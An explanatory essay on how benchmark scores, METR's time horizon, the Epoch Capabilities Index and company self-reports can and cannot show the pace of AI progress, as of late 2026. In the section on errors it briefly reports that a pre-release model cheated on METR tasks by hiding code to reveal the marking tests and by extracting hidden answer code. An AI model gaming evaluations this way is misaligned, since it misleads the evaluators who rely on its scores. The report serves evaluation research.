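# How far benchmark scores, company announcements and self-reports can show the pace of AI progress

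## How a growth rate is read from test scores

The capability growth rate of AI is how much the ability of AI models rises per unit of time, on a stated scale. These models are mostly large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Nobody can observe their ability directly, so researchers infer it, mostly from three kinds of evidence: scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule; announcements by the companies that build the models, often about systems that outsiders cannot test; and reports by people who work with AI of their own uplift, meaning how much more they get done with it than without it.

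In one week of November 2026, benchmark scores, a company announcement and self-reports all bore on whether Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, was reaching a threshold in its safety policy for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives two conditions for meeting it. The company must observe or expect capabilities to advance at twice the fastest rate they sustained before AI contributed much to AI research, and the speed-up must plausibly come from AI doing that research. Anthropic announced in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Its staff had informally estimated their own uplift at about twelvefold. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, released its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)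 the same week. The main measurement it could publish was an index built from benchmark scores.

So a company's safety obligations can depend on a growth rate, as can forecasts. *Against the METR graph*, published by Transformer, quotes the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, calling METR's test of long software tasks "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, by foxphilip, describes the chart METR draws from that test as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a large synthesis of research on AI capabilities and risks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two Berkeley statisticians, credit the chart in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* with helping to start the campaign for a slowdown in AI development, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator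 Bernie Sanders joined. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks this trust in the chart is badly misplaced.

Most current estimates come from either METR's time horizon or the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI maintains.

### The time horizon

A model's time horizon is the task length at which a fitted curve puts the model's chance of success at a stated level, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long skilled humans take to complete the task. Kwa and colleagues (2025) proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* because the real-world meaning of ordinary benchmark scores was unclear, and human working time is a unit that everybody understands.

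The task suite METR adopted in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take humans from about a second to more than 20 hours. A program marks each result as pass or fail. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to work as fast as they can. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which is an average on a logarithmic scale. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary mean is two and a half. There are typically about four human attempts per task. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR has no valid human times for 29% of the tasks and uses an expert's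 estimate instead.

METR then puts the model in a scaffold, software that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. It runs the model six independent times on each task, and each run has a limit on time and on the amount of text the model may process. Reviewers check suspicious runs to see whether the model passed by exploiting the marking program instead of doing the work.

What METR has at this point is a long table of passes and failures, with a human time beside each task. Through it METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shape that falls from near 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones:

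P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

In this formula, t is the time the task takes a human, and h and β are fitted separately for each model. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR also gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that twenty variations on one exercise do not dominate the fit.

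The horizon at any other success rate p follows by setting the curve equal to p and solving for t. METR writes the result as:

p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

A model with h = 16 hours and β = 0.6 has an 80% horizon of about 1.6 hours, a tenth of the headline figure, because 1/p − 1 is 0.25 at an 80% success rate and 0.25 to the power 1/0.6 is about 0.099. The model would fail one in five of the tasks that take a person about 1.6 hours. With a steeper slope of β = 1, the 80% horizon would be 4 hours. The shallower slope is realistic. METR's figures from March 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6, about 12 hours at 50% and a little over one hour at 80%, imply a β of roughly 0.6.

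The horizon measures how long tasks take a person, not how long an AI works on its own. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The person in the comparison is new to the project, like a freelancer in the first week, and someone who already knew the code would often be much quicker. A 50% horizon of two hours describes average success across tasks of about that length, and the chance of success on any one of them may be much higher or lower. METR found that on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest.

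METR estimates the growth rate by plotting the horizons of record-setting models against their release dates, with the horizon on a logarithmic axis, and fitting a straight line. A straight line on that axis means that the horizon doubles at a regular interval, the doubling time. For 2019 to 2025 the doubling time was about seven months, and it is shorter if the line starts later. METR uses release dates only at this last stage, as Nguyen and Fithian point out. It estimates each horizon without them, so the regular doubling is an empirical finding and not built into the method.

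Forecasting from the line takes only simple arithmetic, but it is risky. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes one attempt. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours. At a little under two doublings a year, it would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra suspected that the recent pace was faster and guessed 24 hours. By early March, METR had estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra thought the guess was much too low. However, the 95% confidence interval for METR's estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

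### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's approach requires timing people as they attempt tasks, which is slow and expensive. Epoch AI instead combines existing scores from dozens of benchmarks. This is difficult because different models have taken different tests. Developers stop using old benchmarks once they reach saturation, meaning that the best models score so high that the test no longer distinguishes between them. New benchmarks are so hard that older models would score zero.

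Schools have long had this problem. Suppose one pupil gets 80% on an easy exam and another gets 55% on a hard one. An examiner can't rank them from those marks alone. But if enough other pupils have taken both exams, the examiner can use their marks to work out how much harder the second exam is, and then place everyone on one scale. The statistical methods for doing this are called item response theory. They treat each result as depending on both ability and difficulty, and estimate the two together.

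In the ECI the pupils are models and the papers are benchmarks. Epoch AI gives the expected score of a model on a benchmark as:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how wide a range of models the benchmark can tell apart. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML with a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI with a slope of 0.21. A model has to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. A jump in raw score on ARC-AGI therefore represents much less progress than an equal jump on WeirdML, which is one reason a dramatic rise on a single test is poor evidence of how fast AI is progressing.

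Two tests can be placed on the same scale through a model that has taken both, called an anchor. In an invented example, an old test and a new test both have a slope of 0.1. Model A has taken only the old test and scored 50%, so its capability equals that test's difficulty. Model B, the anchor, scored 80% on the old test and 20% on the new one. Its capability is therefore about 13.9 points (the natural logarithm of 4, divided by 0.1) above the old test's difficulty and 13.9 points below the new test's, so the new test is about 27.7 points harder. Model C has taken only the new test and scored 50%, so its capability equals the new test's difficulty. C is therefore about 27.7 points more capable than A, although the two have never answered the same question.

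With real data, the slopes are unknown too, and one anchor would be a weak basis for estimating them. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairings, and left out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. The current version of the index is stricter and requires each model to have at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near the floor or ceiling give almost no information about a model's ability.

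The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding ten points to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the zero and the unit arbitrarily by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A rise of a given number of points a year therefore means nothing in isolation, as Epoch AI warns, but the ratio of two such rates is meaningful because it does not depend on the choice of zero or unit. The ECI can thus support a claim that progress is twice as fast as before, which is the form of Anthropic's threshold. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI, which includes models it has not released, and this is the index in METR's assessment of the company.

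In METR's curve, ln h plays the role that C plays in Epoch AI's formula, and ln t plays the role of D, which is why Nguyen and Fithian describe the time horizon as an application of item response theory. The two methods differ in how they determine difficulty. METR bases it on how long tasks take people, which gives a unit that is easy to understand but limits the measure to a narrow range of work. Epoch AI infers it from the models' own scores, so it can include many more kinds of test. Because C corresponds to ln h, steady progress appears as a straight line on the ECI and as repeated doubling on the horizon chart. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon.

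Both designs rely on simplifications that their makers admit. Ho and colleagues write that it is "of course not the case" that a single number captures a model's capabilities. They used one mainly for simplicity, then found that it predicted scores fairly well on most benchmarks. They also use average scores per benchmark, whereas item response theory normally uses answers to individual questions. As a result, arbitrarily splitting one benchmark into two would double its influence on the index.

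### Constant and growing error

A horizon that could be anything from 5 to 66 hours may still be useful for working out a growth rate, depending on how the error changes over time. Most disputes about AI growth rates are ultimately about how that error changes.

Think of the measured horizon as the true one multiplied by an inflation factor, where "true" means the horizon that the same method would find if some particular fault were absent. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

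log₂(measured horizon) = log₂(true horizon) + log₂(inflation)

The growth rate is the slope of the logarithm of the measured horizon over time. If the test overstates every model's horizon by the same factor, the doubling time is still correct even though every horizon on the chart is too high. If that factor rises from year to year, the rise adds to the measured growth, and nobody can tell from the chart how much of the growth is real.

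Suppose the measured horizon rises from 15 minutes to 16 hours in 24 months. That is a 64-fold increase, or six doublings, so the measured doubling time is 4 months. Now suppose that inflation grew from 1× to 4× over the same period, perhaps because developers got better at preparing their models for this sort of test. Inflation then accounts for two of the six doublings, so the true horizon at the end is 4 hours and the true doubling time is 6 months.

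The timing of the inflation matters as well. In each row below the true horizon doubles every 6 months:

| Inflation of the measured horizon | Start | Month 12 | Month 24 | Apparent doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 min | 1 h | 4 h | 6 months |
| 4× throughout | 1 h | 4 h | 16 h | 6 months |
| Rises steadily from 1× to 4× | 15 min | 2 h | 16 h | 4 months |
| 1× for a year, then rises to 4× | 15 min | 1 h | 16 h | 6 months, then 3 |

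The last row shows how error can be mistaken for acceleration, a rise in the growth rate itself. Progress is steady, but the measured rate doubles in the second year. Error can also hide growth. If a test increasingly understates the newest models because it no longer has tasks hard enough for them, the true doubling time is shorter than the measured one.

An error leaves the measured growth rate unchanged only if it is constant on the scale used to measure the trend. For the time horizon, this means it must multiply every model's horizon by the same factor. A fault that added 30 minutes to every model's horizon would triple a 15-minute horizon but lengthen a 16-hour one by only about 3%, making growth look too slow. On the ECI, the error must shift every model's score by the same number of points.

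Some real errors have turned out to be close to constant. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, treating the human times as uncertain. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. There was not enough data to test whether stronger people did METR's harder tasks. If so, the recorded times for harder tasks are too short relative to those for easier ones, and this error grows as models advance.

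METR found that, until March 2026, its fitting procedure had made its curves slightly too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. A 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling. For a trend of six doublings in two years, it would lengthen the doubling time from 4 months to about 4.2. For a trend of one doubling in 4 months, it would lengthen the doubling time to nearly 6. Errors of this size therefore distort short trends much more than long ones, which is a problem because the most urgent claims are about the last few months.

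### What has to stay the same

To measure a growth rate, an analyst therefore needs a consistent test more than an accurate one. The scale, testing protocol, inference budget and rule for choosing which models to include should all stay fixed, but in practice each has changed.

The scale changes whenever the tasks do. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the task suite from 170 tasks to 228 and reran 14 models. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, so the doubling time since 2023 went from 165 days to 131 without any change in the models. Between the first GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the old suite gives a 54-fold rise and the new suite a 91-fold one. Combining the old suite's figure for GPT-4 with the new suite's figure for Claude Opus 4.5 would give a 59-fold rise, which matches neither suite's result. Rerunning old models avoids this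 problem but is not always practical. Some are no longer publicly available, and others, such as GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, would have needed significant changes to the scaffold, so METR kept its old estimates for those three in the long-run trend. The ECI has a milder form of the same problem. Epoch AI fits everything jointly, so new data can change the scores of old models, and a growth rate should be calculated from a single edition of the index.

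The test protocol includes the scaffold, the prompts and the marking. METR changed its testing software along with its tasks, and to check the software's effect it ran five models on the old tasks under both systems. GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 minutes under the old software to 6.0 under the new, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. The confidence intervals overlap heavily, and METR attributes only a small share of the overall revision to the software. Still, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better under the old system, which suggests that some models are more sensitive to their scaffold than others.

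The inference budget is the computing that a model uses while it answers, including repeated attempts. Ho and colleagues list it among the settings on which benchmark scores depend heavily. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, discusses whether rising run costs explain the trend. If the newest model gets a hundred times its predecessor's budget, the difference between their scores reflects both ability and budget. No single budget is correct, because making good use of a large one is itself an ability that older models lacked. METR checks whether each model had enough. That rule is consistent, but it allows budgets to rise along with the time horizon, and the trend could look different under a fixed budget.

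The growth rate depends on which models are included. A line through the models that set records at release will differ from a line through all models, and both depend on which models were tested. METR tells readers not to treat its list as a complete record, and in May 2026 the list had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Mixing public and unreleased models can also distort the rate. If a company's internal models are always four months ahead of its public ones, a chart that starts with a public model and ends two years later with an internal one will show 28 months of progress in 24 months, and the company will appear to have sped up.

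## The case that public evidence cannot fix a growth rate

A sceptic can build a serious argument on these changes. An analyst who wants a growth rate needs repeated measurements of one quantity, and although thousands of scores are public, it is far from obvious that two scores from different years measure the same thing. The sceptic claims only that the public record fits too wide a range of growth rates for anyone to pick one, and doesn't have to believe that AI is improving slowly or that anybody is cheating.

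### An audit of the record

The most detailed version of this argument is in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026), a one-author audit of the evidence up to 12 August 2026. Costa set out to forecast when AI would reach certain milestones, partly by relating models' abilities to the computing power used to train them. The paper explains why this forecast was not feasible without strong extra assumptions, although building a database was.

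The database covers 62 AI systems: 27 are closed (the developer keeps the trained model private) and 35 are open-weight (anyone can download the trained model). It also includes 12 benchmark versions and 144 dated events, made up of 62 model releases, 62 benchmark results, and 20 others such as corrections, contamination findings and field experiments.

To relate training compute to ability, Costa needed measures of both for the same systems. Compute estimates exist for 43 of the 62 systems and METR time horizons for 26, but only seven systems have both. All 35 open-weight systems have a compute estimate, but none has a METR horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 have no compute estimate, including all those released in 2026. An analyst can't treat these gaps as random, because companies decide what to disclose and have disclosed less about their newest models. An analyst could draw a line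 through the seven complete cases, but it wouldn't show whether compute, algorithms, data or a bigger inference budget had raised the scores.

A yearly growth rate can still be estimated despite this gap, because it requires release dates, which are public, and not training compute. Compute matters for explaining the rate and for judging whether it will last. Costa accepts that a model based on release dates may be useful without compute data. Open-weight horizons are also completely absent only because Costa took horizons from METR's newer task suite. During 2025, METR published horizons on its older suite for DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2 Thinking and other open-weight models.

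The concentration of sources is a more serious problem. Excluding events that record only a release date, Costa counts 71 events with a substantive number, and 52 of them (73.2%) come from METR's time-horizon programme. Costa also calculates a Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares, which economists use to measure how concentrated a market is. The result is 0.542, the same as if 1.85 sources had contributed equally, although 16 sources appear in the record.

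Costa classes 54 of the audit's 71 events, or 76.1%, as "laboratory releases". Only 17 events fall into the other classes, so this class must include most of the 52 results from METR, an outside tester, and probably includes all of them. The 76.1% therefore doesn't measure how much of the evidence comes from developers, though the label suggests it does.

The 52 results also look like 26 systems entered twice, once for the 50% horizon and once for the 80% horizon. METR calculates both from the same fitted curve, so the second result involves no new testing. Counting each system once would make METR's share 26 of 45 events, or 58%.

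Relying on METR alone would be a problem even if its work were excellent. Suppose each result contains two errors, each with a variance of 1: one peculiar to that model, and one from METR's tasks, human timings or curve-fitting that affects every model alike. The average of 52 results would have a variance of 1/52 + 1, or about 1.02. If 52 separate teams had each designed their own tests, the variance would be 2/52, or about 0.04. Testing more models on the same tasks averages out the errors peculiar to each model but does not reduce the shared error.

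A shared error that changes over time also distorts the growth rate, as METR's fitting mistake did until the correction of March 2026. When discussing the correction, METR (2026) warned that its results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices as models saturated the task suite. Outside checks by ErnestScribbler and by Nguyen and Fithian both used METR's own data, so they could test how much the analysis mattered but not what a different team with different tasks would have measured. Costa doesn't blame METR for this, and credits its openness about its limitations with making the audit possible. There is still no second long-running programme that overlaps with METR's.

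### Joining an old test to a new one

To test how well anchors join an old version of a benchmark to a new one, Costa fits a straight line to their scores:

new score = α + β × old score

Both scores must be on the same kind of scale, such as the logarithm of the time horizon. If β is 1, the new test shifts every model's score by the same amount, and the growth rate doesn't change. If β is 1.2, each doubling on the old test becomes 1.2 doublings on the new one.

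For the seven systems that METR measured on both of its task suites, the estimate of β was 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. Leaving out any one system gave estimates between 1.126 and 1.275. A β of 1.206 would shorten a measured doubling time from six months to about five, with no change in the models.

METR's own estimates also changed when it switched task suites. Its doubling time for models since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, a ratio of 1.23. Its estimate for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but that is a weaker check because both versions use the same figures for the earliest models. METR thinks the new suite is better, but also that the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and it accepted "this slight change in the quantity being estimated". This is close to the sceptic's argument that the measured growth rate depends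 on the choice of tasks.

The mathematical scale can matter as much as the tasks. Costa compared six systems on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The same six pairs of scores gave four different slopes:

| Scale for the scores | Weight of a rise from 80% to 90%, relative to a rise from 50% to 60% | Slope from MMLU to MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
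| Logarithm of the score | 0.65 | 1.984 |
| Raw percentage | 1 | 1.312 |
| Probit | 1.74 | 1.043 |
| Logit | 2 | 0.976 |

The logit scale uses the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, and the probit scale does something similar with the normal distribution. Both count a gain near the ceiling as larger than an equal percentage-point gain in the middle. On those scales, progress on MMLU-Pro is about as fast as on MMLU, but it is 31% faster in raw percentages and nearly twice as fast on the logarithmic scale.

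The full range from 0.976 to 1.984 exaggerates the difficulty, though. A plain logarithm is a poor choice for a score capped at 100%, because it gives the least weight to gains near the cap. The logit and probit slopes differ by only about 7%. Costa calls logit and probit natural choices for bounded scores, but not uniquely correct ones. Costa also points out that MMLU-Pro has different questions, answer options and reasoning demands. The comparison is a stress test of the method and can't establish that the two exams measure one ability.

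With so few shared systems, the comparisons could also miss a real distortion. A test's power is its chance of detecting a real effect, and 80% is a common target. Costa found that both comparisons reach 80% power only when β is about 25% away from 1. Detecting a 10% distortion would take about 31 shared systems for METR's suites and 23 for the MMLU pair, if the noise and the spread of scores stayed the same. A 10% stretch turns a six-month doubling time into one of about five and a half months.

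METR is unlikely to get 31 systems by rerunning old models, since its old suite had estimates for only 33 and some of those are no longer available. Choosing models spread evenly across the whole range of scores would help, because they give a more precise slope than a cluster does. Costa's method also treats the old scores as exact, a weakness the paper acknowledges. Noise in those scores usually flattens a fitted line, so the real stretch between METR's suites may be larger than 1.206.

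### Whether a test measures what its name promises

Even if an analyst joins two tests perfectly into one long series, the series may measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A "reasoning" exam has poor construct validity if candidates can pass it by remembering facts.

Many benchmarks are published without evidence that they measure what they claim to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 benchmarks from leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. Only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence of this kind, known as construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than one in ten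 benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Many used material that was easy to obtain, which can limit a test in ways that are easy to overlook. For example, a benchmark that takes its problems from a maths exam that bans calculators will contain numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

The missing uncertainty estimates may do the most harm when measuring growth rates. A rate depends on the difference between scores, so it contains the errors of both. A three-point gain means little if running the same model again could have moved its score by three points. But the review covers conference papers from 2018 to 2024, many about benchmarks that nobody uses to track progress, so it doesn't show that the time horizon or the ECI is equally weak.

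Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, writing in their own names, reached a similarly bleak view in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* They drew on about 110 critical studies from 2014 to 2024 and sorted the problems into nine groups, ranging from poor documentation to gaming. In one example, a model seemed very good at spotting collapsed lungs on X-rays, but it had learned to spot the chest drains that doctors insert to treat the condition. Its performance fell by more than 20% when images showing the drains were excluded. They conclude that benchmarks cannot, on their own or even as the main evidence, give policymakers the assurances they want about capability and safety. Because they looked for papers that criticise benchmarks, their review is a good catalogue of what can go wrong but does not estimate how often it does.

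Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, makes the more radical argument that benchmark scores do not reliably indicate general ability. A task that requires intelligence from a person may not require it from a machine. Computers, for example, became excellent at chess without becoming generally intelligent. A high mark in a maths exam therefore shouldn't count as evidence of general mathematical competence until somebody has shown that the performance carries over to other problems. Fodor thinks almost nobody has shown this, and that developers' preparation for well-known tests makes such carry-over less likely.

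In one experiment Fodor cites, researchers trained BERT, an early language model, on logic problems. It was nearly perfect on new problems generated by the same method, but when the researchers used another method to sample from the same space of problems, its accuracy dropped, falling close to chance on the harder ones. BERT had learned statistical quirks of the sample instead of the logic. In another experiment, researchers took school arithmetic questions and added irrelevant information that looked important. Models' accuracy fell by as much as 65 percentage points, and by 17 for o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason step by step.

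These results are good evidence that a high score can coexist with a shallow method, but poor evidence about current models, because Fodor was writing in February 2025, when there had been hardly any independent research on reasoning models. They also don't show that growth is slower than it looks. That would require the gap between scores and real competence to widen over time, and the arithmetic results weakly suggest that it is narrowing, since the reasoning model lost far less than the worst-affected one. If older models owed more of their scores to shallow methods than newer ones do, the scores understate progress. Fodor concedes that substantial progress is "undeniable" and objects to exaggerated accounts of its extent.

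More recent data also cast doubt on whether separate benchmarks measure separate abilities. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and discarded eight benchmarks that had saturated or had formatting problems. Models' rankings on one reasoning test matched their rankings on knowledge tests about as well as they matched their rankings on other reasoning tests. In a subset of benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between two tests about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. A chart of progress in "reasoning" may therefore not measure anything distinct from knowledge, or may partly measure how well models handle a scoring format.

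This finding doesn't wholly favour the sceptic, however. If capability tests with different labels rank models in much the same order, it is more reasonable to combine them into one index, as Epoch AI does. Desai and colleagues used only single-turn questions, so their results may not apply to long software tasks like METR's.

### How wide the range is

As Costa repeatedly says, the audit's percentages describe a selected sample. The sample contains only ten benchmark results from outside METR, while Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for the first version of the ECI. Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) used a snapshot of a leaderboard run by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, with 421 model configurations (the same model at different settings counts more than once) on twelve benchmarks, all tested under one system. The public record therefore depends less on METR than the audit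 suggests.

Zhu also found that the scores are closely related. Among the 96 configurations with results on all twelve benchmarks, a single factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the tests shared, and release date explained about half of the variation in that factor. This supports the existence of an upward trend but does not show the speed of that trend, because Zhu first rescaled every benchmark to the same average and spread, which discards the original units.

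METR's figures give a growth rate and allow a rough estimate of how much its uncertainty matters. For models since 2023, the confidence interval for the doubling time ran from 129 to 211 days on the old suite and from 107 to 161 days on the new one. The extremes of these intervals imply that the time horizon grew between 3.3-fold and 10.6-fold a year. If even the slowest rate is overstated by a quarter, about the size of distortion that Costa's comparisons could reliably detect, growth was still about 2.6-fold a year. This range is far too wide to date a milestone, but even its lower end is rapid growth.

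The true range could be wider, because those intervals leave out any drift that affects both suites, and Nguyen and Fithian separately question whether a doubling means the same thing everywhere on the scale. But drift could explain away the newer suite's 91-fold rise between the first GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 only if inflation had also grown 91-fold. Nothing in Costa's audit or the validity reviews suggests an error that large.

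The sceptic's case is much stronger against claims of acceleration. Changing the task suite raised METR's measured growth rate since 2023 by about a quarter, so an apparent speed-up of that size between two periods could easily come from the test. A change of test is less likely to produce a twofold speed-up, which is what Anthropic's threshold requires, but a speed-up that large would have to be measured over a short period with few models, where small errors matter most.

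Costa reaches a milder conclusion than the sceptic, saying that forecasting is not impossible but asking forecasters to state which version of a test they used, how they joined it to earlier versions and how far their sources depend on each other. The paper covers only public evidence, and companies may know much more. When METR assessed Anthropic in October 2026, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

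Gaps in the evidence can hide fast growth as easily as slow growth. METR's newer suite has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, but METR had human timings for only five of them, and it warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable. If models have moved well beyond that point, the suite cannot reliably show how far. METR's November capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

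## The case that the upward trend is real despite flawed tests

METR and Epoch AI accept most of the faults that sceptics find in their measurements, and reported several of them first. Both still conclude that AI has been improving quickly for years. Their case doesn't depend on any one score, since a badly measured model puts only one point on the chart too high or too low. Errors could produce a false upward trend only if they kept growing in the same direction for years, across dozens of models and tests built in different ways.

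### Why a trend can be better than its points

METR estimated a time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released 73 days later. Taken alone, these estimates imply that the time horizon was doubling every two months, but the 95% confidence intervals run from about 3 to 12 hours for the older model and from 5 to 66 hours for the newer one, so the true horizon could have stayed the same or risen more than twentyfold.

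Measuring growth over a longer period largely solves this problem. If each horizon has its own random error with a standard deviation of half a doubling, roughly what the interval for Opus 4.5 implies, then a growth rate calculated from two models 73 days apart would have a standard error of about 3.5 doublings a year. That is more than the growth METR measured since 2023, which was about 2.8 doublings a year. METR's January 2026 data contained eleven record-setting models. With the same error per model, a line through eleven models spread evenly over 2.7 years would have a standard error of about 0.18 doublings a year. METR's own interval, equivalent to 2.3 to 3.4 doublings a year, is wider because it also allows for the possibility that different tasks would have given a different result.

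When ErnestScribbler included uncertainty about how long humans take to do the tasks, the confidence intervals for individual time horizons widened by 14%, but the doubling time barely changed.

Other errors are less random. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators detected and treated cheating. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would be marked on. In another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same scaffold. One such model has little effect on a multi-year trend, but the trend would be wrong if every generation cheated more than the last and the evaluators missed a growing share of it.

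### METR's successive doubling times

METR has published three headline doubling times, each shorter than the one before. In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* put the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months, or 3.3-fold growth a year. METR wrote that capabilities were increasing very rapidly "in some sense", although models still couldn't reliably do relatively low-skilled computer work such as remote executive assistance.

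By that summer, growth looked faster. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2025) estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. METR's January 2026 suite gave a doubling time of 131 days (4.3 months) for models released since 2023, or 6.9-fold growth a year. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites the news site The Information and puts the doubling time in November 2026 at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year.

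The doubling times of 7, 4.3 and 3.6 months cover different years and different tasks, so they can't be read as three measurements of a quickening pace. The choice of years matters a great deal. On the January suite, moving the start of the trend from 2023 to 2024 cut the doubling time from 131 days to 89. The drop from January's 4.3 months to November's 3.6 is not evidence of a further speed-up, because Faisal gives no start date for the November figure and, at about 110 days, it falls within January's confidence interval of 107 to 161 days.

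The evidence for the earlier step is better. METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about one hour in February 2025. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from then, the best model would have reached about three hours by February 2026. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 that month was 12 hours, and even the low end of its wide interval was 5.3 hours, so the horizon grew faster that year than the seven-month trend predicted.

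The exact size of the speed-up is uncertain. On METR's old suite, the confidence interval for the doubling time since 2019 is 162 to 223 days. The interval for models since 2023 overlaps most of that range on the old suite and lies just below it on the new one.

### The November 2026 update

By late 2026 METR needed harder tasks, so for its update of 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that would take people far longer, along with others that were more open-ended. The exponential trend continued on the new suite. According to Faisal, recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

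Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, a limitation the update acknowledges. If the estimates were right for short tasks but twice the true times for the longest ones, the newest models would be credited with one doubling too many. Over two years, that error would turn a true doubling time of 4.2 months into a measured 3.6 months.

The update also included work that a program can't mark. Much of the recent improvement in coding and maths comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This is easiest when a computer can check the answer at once, and harder for work such as choosing a research direction, where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm.

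Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of these judgment tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI evaluations, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

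Models did improve at designing tests. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". If METR had recorded only whether a design was useful, the score would have been zero in both years, hiding the improvement. But nobody can calculate a doubling time from two verbal grades. The suite also has few judgment tasks, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

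Press articles by Newsroom America and Faisal both say the original chart showed a doubling every four months. The original figure was seven months, so readers could easily think that METR's estimate had hardly changed since then.

### Epoch AI's test of acceleration

A trend that appears only on METR's tasks might be peculiar to them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looked for a change of pace on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a measure Epoch AI built from several maths benchmarks, and another it built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

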